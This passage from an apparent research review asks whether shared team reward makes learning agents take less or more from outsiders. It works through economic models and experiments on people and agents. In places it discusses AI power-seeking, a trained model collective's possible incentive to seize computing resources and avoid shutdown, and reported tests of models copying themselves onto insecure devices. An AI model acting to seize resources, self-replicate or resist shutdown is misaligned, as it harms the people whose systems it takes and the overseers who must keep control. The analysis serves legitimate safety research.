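Turner and colleagues consider only single agents, but the equivalence between a team and a planner extends their theorem to teams. Their proof requires finite sets of states and actions, and a team's set of joint actions is finite. If all the members know the current state, their joint policy is a policy in the theorem's sense.

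The theorem requires treating outsiders as part of the environment, so their behaviour must follow a fixed rule. This is reasonable for two neighbours whose policies no longer change, but not for neighbours who learn to fight back, because the team's raids then change how they behave.

A simpler argument about resources doesn't require counting reward functions. A team with 20 computers can do anything it could do with 10, by leaving the rest idle. So if its reward depends only on the work it completes, its best result with 20 is at least as good as with 10, whatever the work is. This assumes that acquiring the extra computers has no drawbacks for the team, but taking them may use up time or provoke retaliation.

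Irreversible damage also limits the argument. Turner and colleagues observe that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, since that closes off options. Stripping an orchard closes off options too, so keeping them open favours controlling the orchard while leaving its trees alive. The one agent that Perolat and colleagues armed with a beam did this. A team that did the same would score well on restraint towards the environment but badly on restraint towards outsiders.

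### Objections to the theorem

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He mainly disputes the further claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The case here requires a much weaker claim, since a team can ruin its neighbours without threatening humanity.

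The bank example still matters, but how much depends on the agents. Agents whose only reward is their team's apples have no other values to weigh against getting apples. Language models may have such values. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up research. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but weaker evidence of how a model would act, rather than answer a question, after long training on a team reward.

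Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as taking resources. Avoiding shutdown explains how an agent that already sought power might keep it, but not why the agent would seek power at all. This objection seems right, and it leaves the conjecture about resources unproven.

Thorstad also objects to the way the theorem counts states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. These states could stand for counting sheep, for example. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could keep agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But if sophisticated agents would treat the whole network as no better than being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. The argument about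 spare computers avoids this problem because it compares what a team can do with more or fewer resources and doesn't count states.

He adds that an agent maximises its own rewards, not a shuffled version of them. In the fork example, an agent whose reward of 5 is on the left will go left, although it would go right under 18 of the 24 arrangements. The count is informative only if the arrangements are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues accept that some may be more likely than others, and that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

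This weakens the case when agents' rewards are unknown, but it has little effect in games like Harvest. The reward there is known to be apples, so nobody has to infer it by counting possible rewards.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Disempowering neighbours could limit a team's options in the same way. In Cleanup, a team has good reason to look after outsiders who clean the river. But the bias against chance could also lead a team to shut out unpredictable neighbours, if that makes them easier to plan around.

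Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems that desire power with nation-states. They write that a state that seeks power need not destroy its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An ordinary team reward gives no weight to outsiders' welfare. If a team spares outsiders, it must be because they are useful to the team or because of something its members learned from another source.

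### What trained teams can find and coordinate

Training rarely produces optimal policies, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They expect their main conclusions to generalise anyway, partly because researchers keep improving learned policies towards the optimum. In the appendix, they redefine power in terms of the best policies that an agent knows. In their example, the first path leads to three outcomes and the second to two, but the agent has almost no chance of discovering how to reach two of the first path's outcomes, so the second path gives it more power.

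A coordinated raid may be this kind of hard discovery, since it could require several members to leave their own trees at the same moment, with no reward until they have learned to work together. A team might leave its neighbours alone for thousands of episodes only because it hasn't learned how to raid them. If so, teams should take more from outsiders as they train and become more skilled, which the removal view gives no reason to expect.

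SocialJax agents mostly remained restrained among selfish strangers. This is mild evidence against the view that acquisitiveness moves to the team, since a team that maximised its own return might have competed harder for the apples. But those agents had never trained with outsiders, and more experience might have changed their behaviour.

Imperfect communication limits what a team can do, but it doesn't change what the team is rewarded for. Each member can act only on what it has seen and heard, so the team can't carry out some joint policies. If a raid works only when two members go together, and each independently decides to go half the time, the raid succeeds a quarter of the time.

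Poor information can also protect outsiders by accident. Members that can't tell outsiders from teammates have to treat both alike, and may leave everyone's apples alone. This protection is unreliable because better communication would remove it, and developers have good reason to improve communication.

### What human groups do

Studies of people working for a group's benefit give some idea of whether cooperation inside a group goes with competition outside it. Psychologists have often compared groups with individuals in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by competing but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) reviewed 130 of these comparisons and found that groups facing groups generally competed more than individuals facing individuals.

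The gap was larger when members decided jointly than when they decided separately. This fits the idea that a team becomes more competitive as it acts more like one decision-maker. Free communication and a severe conflict of interest also widened the gap. The gap was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate, cooperating or competing to match what the other side had done.

Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to greater fear and greed between groups. Neither explanation applies easily to trained agents. People often expect a group to be less trustworthy than an individual, but agents that learn from scratch start with no such expectation. People may also find it easier to choose selfishly when other members of their group support the choice and share the blame, but an agent in Harvest has no blame to avoid.

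Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) asked whether people who sacrifice for their group want to help it or to harm its rival. They put people into two groups of three and gave each person 10 tokens. Players could keep each token for 2 units of money or put it into one of two pools. A token in the first pool paid 1 unit to each member of the player's own group. A token in the second did the same and took 1 unit from each member of the other group.

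Contributing to either pool left a player 1 unit worse off and the group as a whole 1 unit better off. Players put almost all their contributions into the pool that harmed nobody. When group members could talk among themselves beforehand, they cooperated more with each other but did not harm the other group more.

This is good evidence against the idea that loyalty to a group brings hostility towards outsiders. It is weaker evidence against the view that acquisitiveness moves to the team, because the harmful pool earned the players' group no more than the harmless one did. In a comparison game where the harmful pool was the only way to help the group, players gave more to it. This suggests that people avoid harming outsiders more readily when the harm brings their own group no extra benefit.

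Trained agents may lack even that restraint. A reward that ignores outsiders makes the two pools equally good, so training doesn't favor the harmless one. An agent could end up using whichever pool it happened to try first. Language models may be closer to people in this respect, because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them on a team reward.

### Groups that outgrow their resources

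Carsten De Dreu and colleagues describe a slower route from cooperation to conflict in *Group Cooperation, Carrying-Capacity Stress, and Intergroup Conflict* (2020). A group that cooperates well prospers and expands until it needs more than its surroundings can provide, a condition they call carrying-capacity stress. Its neighbours then stand between it and the resources it lacks, and the cooperation that made the group successful also makes it better at fighting them. Nobody has to dislike outsiders at the start, since the conflict can be an unintended result of cooperation.

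The account is a theoretical framework, and it doesn't describe the agents in Harvest, because the number of players there stays the same however well they do. A group of language models can grow, since each additional copy needs only computing power.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Avalon-M1*, which describes a language model they trained to work in teams on a collective reward. They write that the performance of such collectives scales with group size, which may create instrumental incentives to seize resources in more capable systems. They add that long-term objectives may strengthen the incentive to survive and so make a collective harder to shut down.

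The team's incentive to add agents would depend on whether the reward counts the computing power they use. If it doesn't, the team gains by adding any agent that raises its return. If it does, the team gains only until the penalty for another agent's computing power exceeds what that agent contributes. Adding agents also stops helping once coordinating them takes as much effort as they save.

Zarov and colleagues support the link between size and seizing resources by citing a post by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes the post's experiments, which tested whether small models could copy themselves onto poorly secured household devices without human help. Such tests help show whether AI systems could take computing power, but not whether a shared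 reward would give them a reason to. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and one of the outside experts who doubted that the threat was as serious as the post suggested. Zarov and colleagues present the incentive to seize resources as a concern about more capable systems, not as something they observed in theirs.

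## The case that it depends on how resources are won

On the third view, the effect of shared reward depends on what an agent's actions do to its teammates, whereas the first two views each describe one general effect. Shared reward makes the agent count its teammates' gains and losses along with its own. The agent therefore picks fewer apples when picking them leaves fewer for its teammates, but fights harder to drive a rival group off a field because that helps the whole team.

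In two standard economic models, the effect of shared reward depends on how agents get resources. When agents draw on a common pool, sharing their rewards makes them take less. When two groups compete for a prize, sharing rewards within each group makes its members compete harder. Both models assume that agents calculate perfectly and don't have to learn, so they illustrate the idea but aren't evidence of how trained agents behave.

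### Drawing on a common pool

Suppose 12 agents fish the same lake. Each chooses an effort *x*, and *X* is the total effort of all 12. A unit of effort earns 12 − *X*, because every extra boat makes the fish harder to catch for everybody. An agent therefore earns

*x*(12 − *X*)

One more unit of effort brings in 12 − *X*, but it also lowers the return on the agent's own *x* units by 1 each. The agent does best where these balance, at *x* = 12 − *X*. The same holds for a team that pools everything and acts as one party. If *k* parties decide this way, they all choose the same effort, so *X* = *k*(12 − *X*), which gives

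*X* = 12*k*/(*k* + 1)

Each party puts in 12/(*k* + 1) and earns the square of that amount.

| How the 12 agents share reward | Parties | Total effort | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 12 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Four teams of three | 4 | 9.6 | 23.0 |
| Two teams of six | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| One team of twelve | 1 | 6 | 36 |

Twelve agents acting separately overfish so much that they lose most of the catch the lake could yield. Two rival teams still overfish, but much less.

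If six agents pool their rewards and the other six stay on their own, there are seven parties, and each party puts in 12/8 = 1.5.

| | Effort before | Effort after | Earnings before | Earnings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six that pool, together | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 2.25 |
| The six outsiders, together | 5.5 | 9 | 5.1 | 13.5 |

The team takes far less than its members did, and the outsiders take more. Each outsider ends up earning as much as the whole team. The lake benefits only slightly, since total effort falls from 11.1 to 10.5.

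Economists call this result the merger paradox. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) shows it for firms that choose how much to produce, where each firm's output lowers the price for all of them. The equations are the same as for the lake. A merged firm cuts its output to keep the price up, its rivals expand, and it can end up with less profit than its parts earned separately. The earlier working paper, *Losses from Merger* (1980), shows that in a simple industry of identical firms, a merger loses money unless at least 80% of the firms join. If nine of the 12 agents in the lake pooled, they would still lose, but ten would gain a little.

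Salant and colleagues split the change into two steps. Applied to the lake, the first step holds the outsiders' effort at 5.5, and the team cuts its own to 3.2 and doubles its earnings to 10.4. In the second, the outsiders fish more, which makes the team cut back further, to 1.5, and wipes out the gain. Separating the steps shows that the team would fish less even if the outsiders didn't respond, but that it ends up worse off only because they do. Firms that foresaw this loss might decide not to merge, but agents have no such choice if a developer sets their reward.

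### Competing for a prize

In the other model, two groups of *n* agents compete for a prize worth *V*. If one group spends *A* in total and the other spends *B*, the first wins with probability *A*/(*A* + *B*), and neither gets its spending back. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this kind of contest to study lobbying and similar rivalries. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2007), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, cite the example of US mobile phone licences worth about $1 billion, for which applicants spent some $400 million on entering the lotteries.

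Suppose the members of a group split the prize equally, but each bears its own costs. One more unit of spending raises the group's chance of winning by *B*/(*A* + *B*)², and the member that spends it would get *V*/*n* from a win. It stops spending where

(*V*/*n*) · *B*/(*A* + *B*)² = 1

The groups are alike, so *A* = *B*, and each group spends *V*/(4*n*).

If the members pool their costs as well as the prize, each group acts as one party that gains the whole of *V*. The condition becomes *V* · *B*/(*A* + *B*)² = 1, and each group spends *V*/4. With a prize of 100 and five members in each group, spending per group rises from 5 to 25 because members no longer free-ride. When costs were not pooled, each member bore the full cost of its effort but got only a fifth of the benefit, so it left most of the fighting to others.

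The extra spending achieves nothing overall, because each group still wins half the time. But each group does better by pooling, whatever the other does. The table shows a group's expected earnings after costs.

| | Other group's members bear their own costs | Other group pools everything |
|---|---|---|
| This group's members bear their own costs | 45 | 13.9 |
| This group pools everything | 69.4 | 25 |

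If only one group pools its rewards, it spends 13.9 against the other's 2.8 and wins five times out of six. The outsiders' earnings fall from 45 to 13.9. In the lake, by contrast, pooling left the six agents that did it worse off and the outsiders better off.

Many papers study such contests. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, consider prizes that benefit every member of the winning group, such as a favourable policy. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, considers a fixed prize that the winners divide. Free-riding weakens a group, but Nitzan examines how it can also reduce the resources that groups waste on the fight.

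Partial concern for teammates has a smaller effect in the same direction. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, finds that in a contest between groups of two, effort is proportional to 1 plus the weight each member gives to its teammate's payoff. Members that value a teammate's payoff as much as their own exert twice as much effort as selfish members.

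The reward-sharing formula from the opening section, where *w* is the degree of sharing, gives the same pattern for both models. All 12 agents in the lake share with each other, while each group in the contest shares among its own five members.

| Degree of sharing, *w* | Total effort in the lake | Spending per group in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
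| 1 | 6 | 25 |

Most of the change comes close to full sharing. An experiment that stopped at *w* = 0.5 could easily miss it in either direction.

### Why the starting point matters

The two models differ in how agents divide resources before pooling, as well as in how they win them. Each agent in the lake keeps its own catch, whereas the members of a group in the contest already split the prize. Much of the contrast between the models comes from the first difference.

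Suppose the ten agents in the contest fight as individuals, and the winner keeps all 100. With *k* separate contestants, total spending is *V*(*k* − 1)/*k*, so the ten spend 90, or 45 for every five. If they form two teams of five that pool everything, each team spends only 25, because teammates no longer fight each other. If only five of them pool and the other five still fight alone, the pooled five cut their combined spending from 45 to 13.9, but their combined earnings fall from 5 to 2.8, as in the merger paradox.

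The effect of pooling therefore can't be predicted from whether a situation is called a common pool or a contest. *Putting Free-Riding to Work* (Heintzelman, Salant and Schott, 2008) shows that the formula for a common fishery also describes a contest whose prize grows with total effort. It studies partnerships in which members split revenue equally but each pays its own costs. Sharing revenue reduces effort in two ways. Each member gets a share of its partners' catch, so it has a reason not to reduce that catch by fishing more. It also gives away part of its own catch while still paying for all its effort. If the partners pool costs as well, the first reason for restraint remains but the second disappears. Even in a fishery, then, a partnership that already shares revenue will fish harder if it starts to pool costs.

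Whether pooling rewards increases or reduces taking depends on how one member's effort affected the others before they pooled. If each agent keeps what it takes, its taking mostly hurts its teammates, and pooling restrains it. If the whole group gains no matter who makes the effort, each agent does too little from the group's point of view, and pooling makes it do more. This view therefore predicts that shared reward will reduce taking where taking damages a source the members depend on, and increase it where members can seize or defend something together and all benefit.

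Full pooling can raise or lower the amount groups spend competing, depending on how they would otherwise share the prize. In Nitzan's model, groups divide part of the prize equally and the rest according to effort. If two groups of five compete for a prize of 100 and divide a fraction *a* of it by effort, they spend 10 + 80*a* in total. If each group pools everything, they spend 50 in total. Full pooling therefore raises spending if *a* would have been below one half, and lowers it if *a* would have been above one half. *Endogenous Sharing Rules in Collective-Group Rent-Seeking* (Lee, 1995) finds that two equal groups that choose their own rules will divide the prize entirely by effort, and so waste as much as individuals would. In that case, full pooling would lower spending.

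The SocialJax results are weak evidence of the same split in trained agents. Under common reward, the agents left more apples unpicked in Harvest but collected more gold in Coop Mining. The miners weren't taking gold from outsiders, though, so this shows only that shared reward can increase the amount agents collect together.

### How people behaved in both settings

In *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment similar to the lake example. In each round, 12 students divided their effort between a private activity with a fixed return and a common resource that paid less per unit the more they all used it. In some sessions, each student kept what they took. In others, the students formed three groups of four that split their output equally, while each member still bore the cost of their own effort.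 Some of these groups could also chat before deciding.

| Arrangement | Predicted total effort | Observed total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own take | 288 | 284 |
| Groups share output, no communication | 156 | 150 |
| Groups share output and talk among themselves | 234 | 228 |

The best total for all 12 was 156. The lake's formula, with 312 in place of 12, gives the predictions of 288 for 12 parties and 234 for three. Members who could talk behaved much as if each group were a single party, although their agreements were not binding.

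This experiment supports both halves of the argument. Groups that acted as one took less than individuals, but considerably more than groups whose members left the work to each other. The increase depended on partners being able to coordinate. It was smaller when Buckley and colleagues reshuffled the groups every round (187), and smaller still when the groups people talked in differed from the groups they shared output with (167). Each figure comes from only four sessions, but the results are close to the predictions.

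The evidence from contests fits the theory less well. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, two teams of four competed for a prize that gave each member of the winning team 1,000 points, and every player paid for their own spending. The theory predicts that each team will spend 250 points, whatever its size, because each member values a win at 1,000 and would rather the others paid for it. On average, teams spent more than four times that. A team that pooled everything would value the prize at 4,000 and spend 1,000, so these teams spent at least as much as they would have if they had shared their costs.

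Concern for teammates can't be the whole explanation, since individuals who competed one against one also overspent, though teams spent about twice as much. People may also enjoy winning, and an agent trained only on reward would have that motive only if the reward included it.

### What changes without the assumptions

In the lake example, the team takes the others' effort as given when it chooses its own. If the team can instead commit first and knows how the outsiders will respond, it has less reason to hold back, because they will increase their effort if it reduces its own. It puts in 6, compared with a total of 5.5 when its members act separately, and the outsiders' earnings fall from 5.1 to 4.4. Salant and colleagues likewise point out that a merged firm that anticipates its rivals' reactions produces more and never loses by merging. A single agent that moved first would also put in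 6, so pooling alone doesn't cause the increase. But a team that coordinates well may find it easier to commit than six separate agents would.

A team that pools its rewards shows restraint towards outsiders in a common pool if it adjusts to them. That restraint may vanish if the team has learned to make outsiders adjust to it, which is the most serious weakness in the claim that pooling restrains a team.

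The contest depends less on how outsiders respond. If one group pools while the other keeps spending 5, the pooled group spends about 17, which is less than 25 but more than three times what it spent before. If the outsiders give up, the pooled group can win everything with almost no effort, so its spending would be a poor measure of its acquisitiveness.

Both models also assume equal abilities. If only one member of a team can fish, pooling changes nothing, because that member's fishing cannot reduce a teammate's catch. In a contest, unequal strength makes both sides spend less. If one unit of one group's spending is as effective as nine units of the other's, each pooled group spends 9, compared with 25 when they are equally strong. If members bore their own costs, each group would spend 1.8, so pooling still multiplies spending by five.

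Members may also value the prize differently. Nitzan and Ueda argue in *Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* that this normally prevents a group from using cost-sharing to get the right effort from each member. Full team reward avoids the problem because every member trains on the same reward.

The models leave out punishment, which can end free-riding on a fight even without shared reward. Abbink and colleagues let some players give up 1 point to take 3 from a teammate. Players did this, although purely self-interested players never would, and by the final rounds their teams were spending more than twice as much on the contest as teams without punishment. Direct spending alone used up over three quarters of the prize. A team of agents could therefore become aggressive without shared reward if its members can penalise those that hold back.

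No one in the lake can keep others out, either. Once a team can do so, access becomes worth competing for, and every member benefits when one of them guards it. Fishing crews both share income and guard territory. Heintzelman and colleagues report that 147 groups in Japan were pooling their income in 1988, and that the main reason, according to interviews with skippers, was to avoid crowding at the best spots. They add that partnerships have been effective at defending their territory against outsiders, and cite research on the Maine lobster fishery.

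## Whether a higher group return means less taking

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent earns a point by picking an apple, so a group's collective return is the number of apples it took, minus any fines. When shared reward raises that return, the group has taken more apples. In SocialJax's open Harvest, agents with a common reward collected more apples and also left more on the trees, because they had stopped racing each other.

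The fuller trees support the view that shared reward removes acquisitiveness, while the bigger crop fits the view that acquisitiveness moves to the team. The example of a single owner with no rivals shows why fuller trees and a bigger crop occur together.

### One owner and a stock that regrows

Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish. If *S* tonnes remain after fishing, then before the next step the stock grows by

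0.2*S*(1 − *S*/100)

The fish stock grows slowly when few fish remain to breed or when the lake is nearly full. Growth peaks at *S* = 50, at 5 tonnes per step.

One owner controls the lake, fishing costs nothing, and each tonne earns 1. Leaving one more tonne in the water means giving up 1 now, but it changes the growth at every later step by 0.2(1 − 2*S*/100). An owner with a discount rate of *d* values an income of 1 per step at 1/*d* today, so it does best to leave fish up to the point where

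0.2(1 − 2*S*/100) = *d*

The discount rate *d* and the discount factor γ both measure impatience, with γ = 1/(1 + *d*). A fully patient owner (*d* = 0) holds the stock at 50 and takes 5 tonnes a step indefinitely. At *d* = 0.1, the owner holds the stock at 25 and takes 3.75 tonnes a step. At *d* = 0.2 or above, the owner depletes the stock completely.

The table shows what three plans are worth today to an owner that starts with a full lake. For example, an owner that keeps 25 tonnes in the lake takes 75 tonnes at once and 3.75 per step after that. At *d* = 0.1, this plan is worth 75 + 37.5 = 112.5.

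| Discount rate | Hold 50 | Hold 25 | Take everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 550 | 450 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 93.75 | 100 |

The owner that empties the lake has no rivals. Full team reward puts a group in the same position, so removing rivalry doesn't protect the stock by itself. A united group conserves the stock only if it is patient enough to value what it could take later. Conserving can also mean taking more in total. Over 100 steps, the owner that keeps the stock at 50 tonnes takes 550 tonnes, while the owner that empties the lake takes 100.

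Researchers set how patient trained agents are by choosing a discount factor. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99, at which the owner of the lake would hold about 47 tonnes. The same reasoning applies to the last apple in a patch of Harvest. Suppose four empty spots lie close enough to it to regrow, each with a 0.5% chance per step. If the team spares the apple and picks the new ones as they appear, it gains about 0.02 apples per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, those future apples are worth about 2 apples today, so a perfectly united team would spare the last one. At 0.9, they are worth only 0.18, so the team would eat it. A team that knew when the episode would end would also strip the trees in the final steps, because any apples left would add nothing to its return.

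### When owners conserve

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that in special circumstances a rational sole owner could deliberately drive a resource to the brink of extinction, as Munro and Sumaila (2015) recount in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*. Economists had thought that ownership would be enough to protect a fishery. A 1962 study of Pacific halibut had concluded that a private owner, however impatient, would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The simple example above has a threshold of 0.2. Clark's more rigorous condition requires a discount rate above twice the growth rate, or above 0.4 in that example, and a last fish that is still worth catching.

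The example also leaves out the cost of fishing, which usually rises as fish become scarce. Suppose it costs 20/*S* to catch a tonne, so that fishing stops paying once the stock falls to 20. Under Munro and Sumaila's general rule, the fully patient owner then holds 60 tonnes instead of 50, and the owner with a discount rate of 0.2 holds about 37 instead of none. Fraser, Roberts and Brock report in *The economics of species extinction* that, because of this rising cost, many researchers doubt that overharvesting alone would wipe out a species. Fish that swim in dense schools are an exception, since they stay easy to catch even when few remain.

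Economists still disagree about how often owners have reason to deplete what they own. *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* finds that in all four fisheries it examines, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, maintain that the fear of extinction under private ownership is "not baseless". The dispute is about prices, costs and growth rates. In both sides' models, an owner that cares only about profit conserves the stock when that is more profitable than depleting it.

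Travel time also affects how to interpret a full map in Harvest. An agent could pick nearer apples in the time it takes to walk to a distant one, so some apples may remain unpicked only because they are out of the way.

The condition of the stock at the start can also matter. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, studies an owner for whom each extra fish caught is worth less than the one before, and a species that dies out if its numbers fall below a minimum. If the stock is close to that minimum, and some fish below it are still worth catching, even an owner with a low discount rate does best to fish it to extinction, because rebuilding the stock would take too long. A team could therefore look after a healthy orchard and strip a nearly bare one without any change in what it wants. An experiment that starts every episode with healthy trees would show only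 the careful behaviour.

### Four measures of a group's behaviour

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of group behaviour, because the returns of individual agents said little about what was happening to the group as a whole. In their game, a hit from the beam costs an agent time in play but no points. For *N* agents with returns *R*ᵢ, the measures are:

- Efficiency: the total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps.
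- Equality: 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ), which is 1 when everyone earns the same.
- Sustainability: the average step at which agents collect their rewards.
- Peace: the average number of agents in play at each step.

These measures moved in different directions during training. At first, agents stopped using the beam, so peace rose while sustainability slipped. After the orchard began to collapse, they learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, and later even when apples were more plentiful. Peace then fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the orchard ended up in much worse condition. The agents had learned to shut each other out, but someone who saw only the efficiency and sustainability figures would have concluded that the group was learning restraint.

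To see whether these measures could detect acquisitiveness in a team, suppose five agents with a team reward share a map with two neighbours. At first, each of the seven picks 100 apples at a steady pace over 1,000 steps. The team then learns to use the beam to keep both neighbours out of play and harvests their trees too, again at a steady pace. Each member now picks 140 apples, and the neighbours get none.

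| Measure | Counted over all seven agents | Counted over the team only |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.7 before, 0.7 after | 0.5 before, 0.7 after |
| Equality | 1 before, 0.71 after | 1 before, 1 after |
| Sustainability | 500 before, 500 after | 500 before, 500 after |
| Peace | 7 before, 5 after | 5 before, 5 after |

The takeover shows up in equality and peace only if the researchers count the neighbours. If they count only the team, it shows up only as higher efficiency. Sustainability doesn't change even when the neighbours are counted, because they no longer eat and so have no collection times to average. It can also rise when a team does damage. If the team had picked its own 500 apples steadily and stripped 200 from the neighbours' trees at step 900, its average collection time would have gone up from 500 to 614.

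None of the four measures counts how many trees or apples a group controls, and even equality and peace reflect accumulation only indirectly. Equality also falls when one agent is better at picking, and peace stays high if a team keeps neighbours out by standing in a doorway.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues come closer with four indicators: each agent's consumption, the apples still on the map, the inequality of consumption, and how long agents go between meals. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, which limits how far a good score can make up for a bad one. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 give 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.81. However, each score compares a disrupted run with an undisturbed one, so a group that always keeps its tree nearly bare could score well if the disruption made little difference.

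### Holding territory

Agents in these games can't hoard apples, but they can secure a future supply by holding territory. When Perolat and colleagues gave only one agent the beam, it kept control of its own trees while the others depleted most of the map outside its territory.

In another experiment, every agent had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. When each region had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. On one of these maps, apples grew faster in one region than in the rest, and the other agents never caught up. Removing the walls or adding entrances took away the advantage of learning first. Perolat and colleagues trained these agents on individual rewards, so the results show that territory can be worth holding but don't show whether teams hold more of it.

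They also compared agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. Late in training, an agent earned more by using it, whatever the others did. The group earned most when seven agents refrained and the rest kept using it. If a team had to choose between these two policies for each member, the mix with the highest shared return would still include some agents that shut others out. A team could probably do better with policies that neither kind of agent had learned, such as having everyone pick slowly. But a group can raise its collective return while some members still exclude others.

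### Worlds where agents can store what they take

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents consume an apple as soon as they touch it, so they cannot build up a store of apples. These games can show whether agents pick too fast, but not whether they would stockpile if they could. The dispute depends on stockpiling because acquisitiveness partly means holding more than the task needs.

To test for acquisitiveness, researchers need a world with inventories or money. They would train some groups on individual reward and others on team reward, then count what each group holds.

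Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups of language-model agents that can store what they harvest. The agents share a stock that grows by the same rule as the lake, with a growth rate of 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. In each round, an agent consumes a fixed amount and keeps any surplus as wealth. It can also give up some of its wealth to punish another agent, which then loses wealth too. An agent starves if its wealth falls below zero.

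Because consumption is fixed, this world has a definition of enough, which Harvest lacks. Each run lasts at most 50 rounds. If an agent consumes 1 unit a round, then with ten rounds left it needs at most 10 units, plus a reserve for punishments. If it knows when the run will end, anything beyond that is surplus.

Gupta and colleagues instead measure how many rounds pass before the stock collapses or an agent starves, and how close the group's harvest comes to the sustainable maximum. Groups that could neither vote on a shared rule nor learn from each other's results lasted about 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. In the rich environment, groups that started with altruistic norms sometimes took so little that members starved, so a low harvest can also be a mistake. The agents had no explicit reward, so the study doesn't compare team and individual reward. Gupta and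 colleagues suggest comparing these agents with reinforcement-learning agents in economic games that have explicit rewards, such as Fruit Market, a game used to study bartering.

An experiment of this kind would also have to allow for shared risk. Suppose each of five agents has a 10% chance of losing its harvest in any round and needs 1 unit to get through the round. If they can't share, each keeps 1 unit in reserve, for a total of 5. If they pool their stores, 2 units are enough in 99% of rounds. The team would therefore hold less than the five agents would separately, even if its members were just as eager to accumulate. A fair comparison would subtract the reserve that each arrangement needs and compare what remains.

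### Doing the task well or taking more than it needs

Someone who thinks shared reward removes acquisitiveness can reply that a bigger crop has nothing to do with acquisitiveness. The agents' task was to collect apples, every apple earned a point, and agents with a shared reward did the task better. If nobody else uses the orchard and the trees stay healthy, the team takes nothing at others' expense, and any definition that counted it as acquisitive would also count every competent harvester.

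That reply seems right about Harvest, but it also weakens the case for the removal view. If a higher return is only good performance, it isn't evidence that agents have become less acquisitive either. The fuller trees don't settle whether they have, because a patient team that wanted as many apples as possible would also leave apples on them. A task that rewards every apple sets no amount that counts as enough, so an agent that merely does the task behaves just like one that wants everything it can get.

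One way to separate them is to cap the reward, for example by paying a team for its first 200 apples and nothing after that. The team should be judged by what it does once it reaches the cap, because its earlier behaviour can mislead. In the lake example, an owner whose total reward was capped at 100 would empty a full lake at once if it discounted the future at all, since it would have no use for later fish. It would look greedier than an owner without a cap, even though it wanted less.

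The agents also have to train with the cap. Agents that trained without one would probably keep picking out of habit. Even agents that trained with one would have no reason to stop if extra apples didn't lower their reward. Researchers could show the agents a running total and subtract a small amount, perhaps 0.01 points, for each apple beyond the cap. If a well-trained team still picked past the cap, that would be good evidence of a tendency to take more than the task needs.

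In a world with storage, researchers could also test whether a team keeps stock it could never use. They would need to decide beforehand how large a reserve is sensible, because an agent facing uncertain harvests has good reason to save. Even under a capped reward, a team might also have an instrumental reason to guard a second orchard, in case the first one fails. But once the team has reached its cap, its neighbours could pick the remaining apples without reducing its reward. If it still used the beam to keep them away, it would be holding trees it had no use for.

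## How teams treat other teams, and what a wider reward changes

The three views differ most clearly on how a team treats outsiders. If shared reward removes acquisitiveness, a team should take less from outsiders than its members would have taken separately. If it moves acquisitiveness to the team, the team should take at least as much. If the effect depends on how agents win resources, the same kind of team should treat outsiders well in some games and badly in others.

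A fair test needs at least two teams and a game that doesn't reward one team for harming the other. Much of the early work on teams of learning agents used games that do reward this.

### Games that reward an opponent's loss

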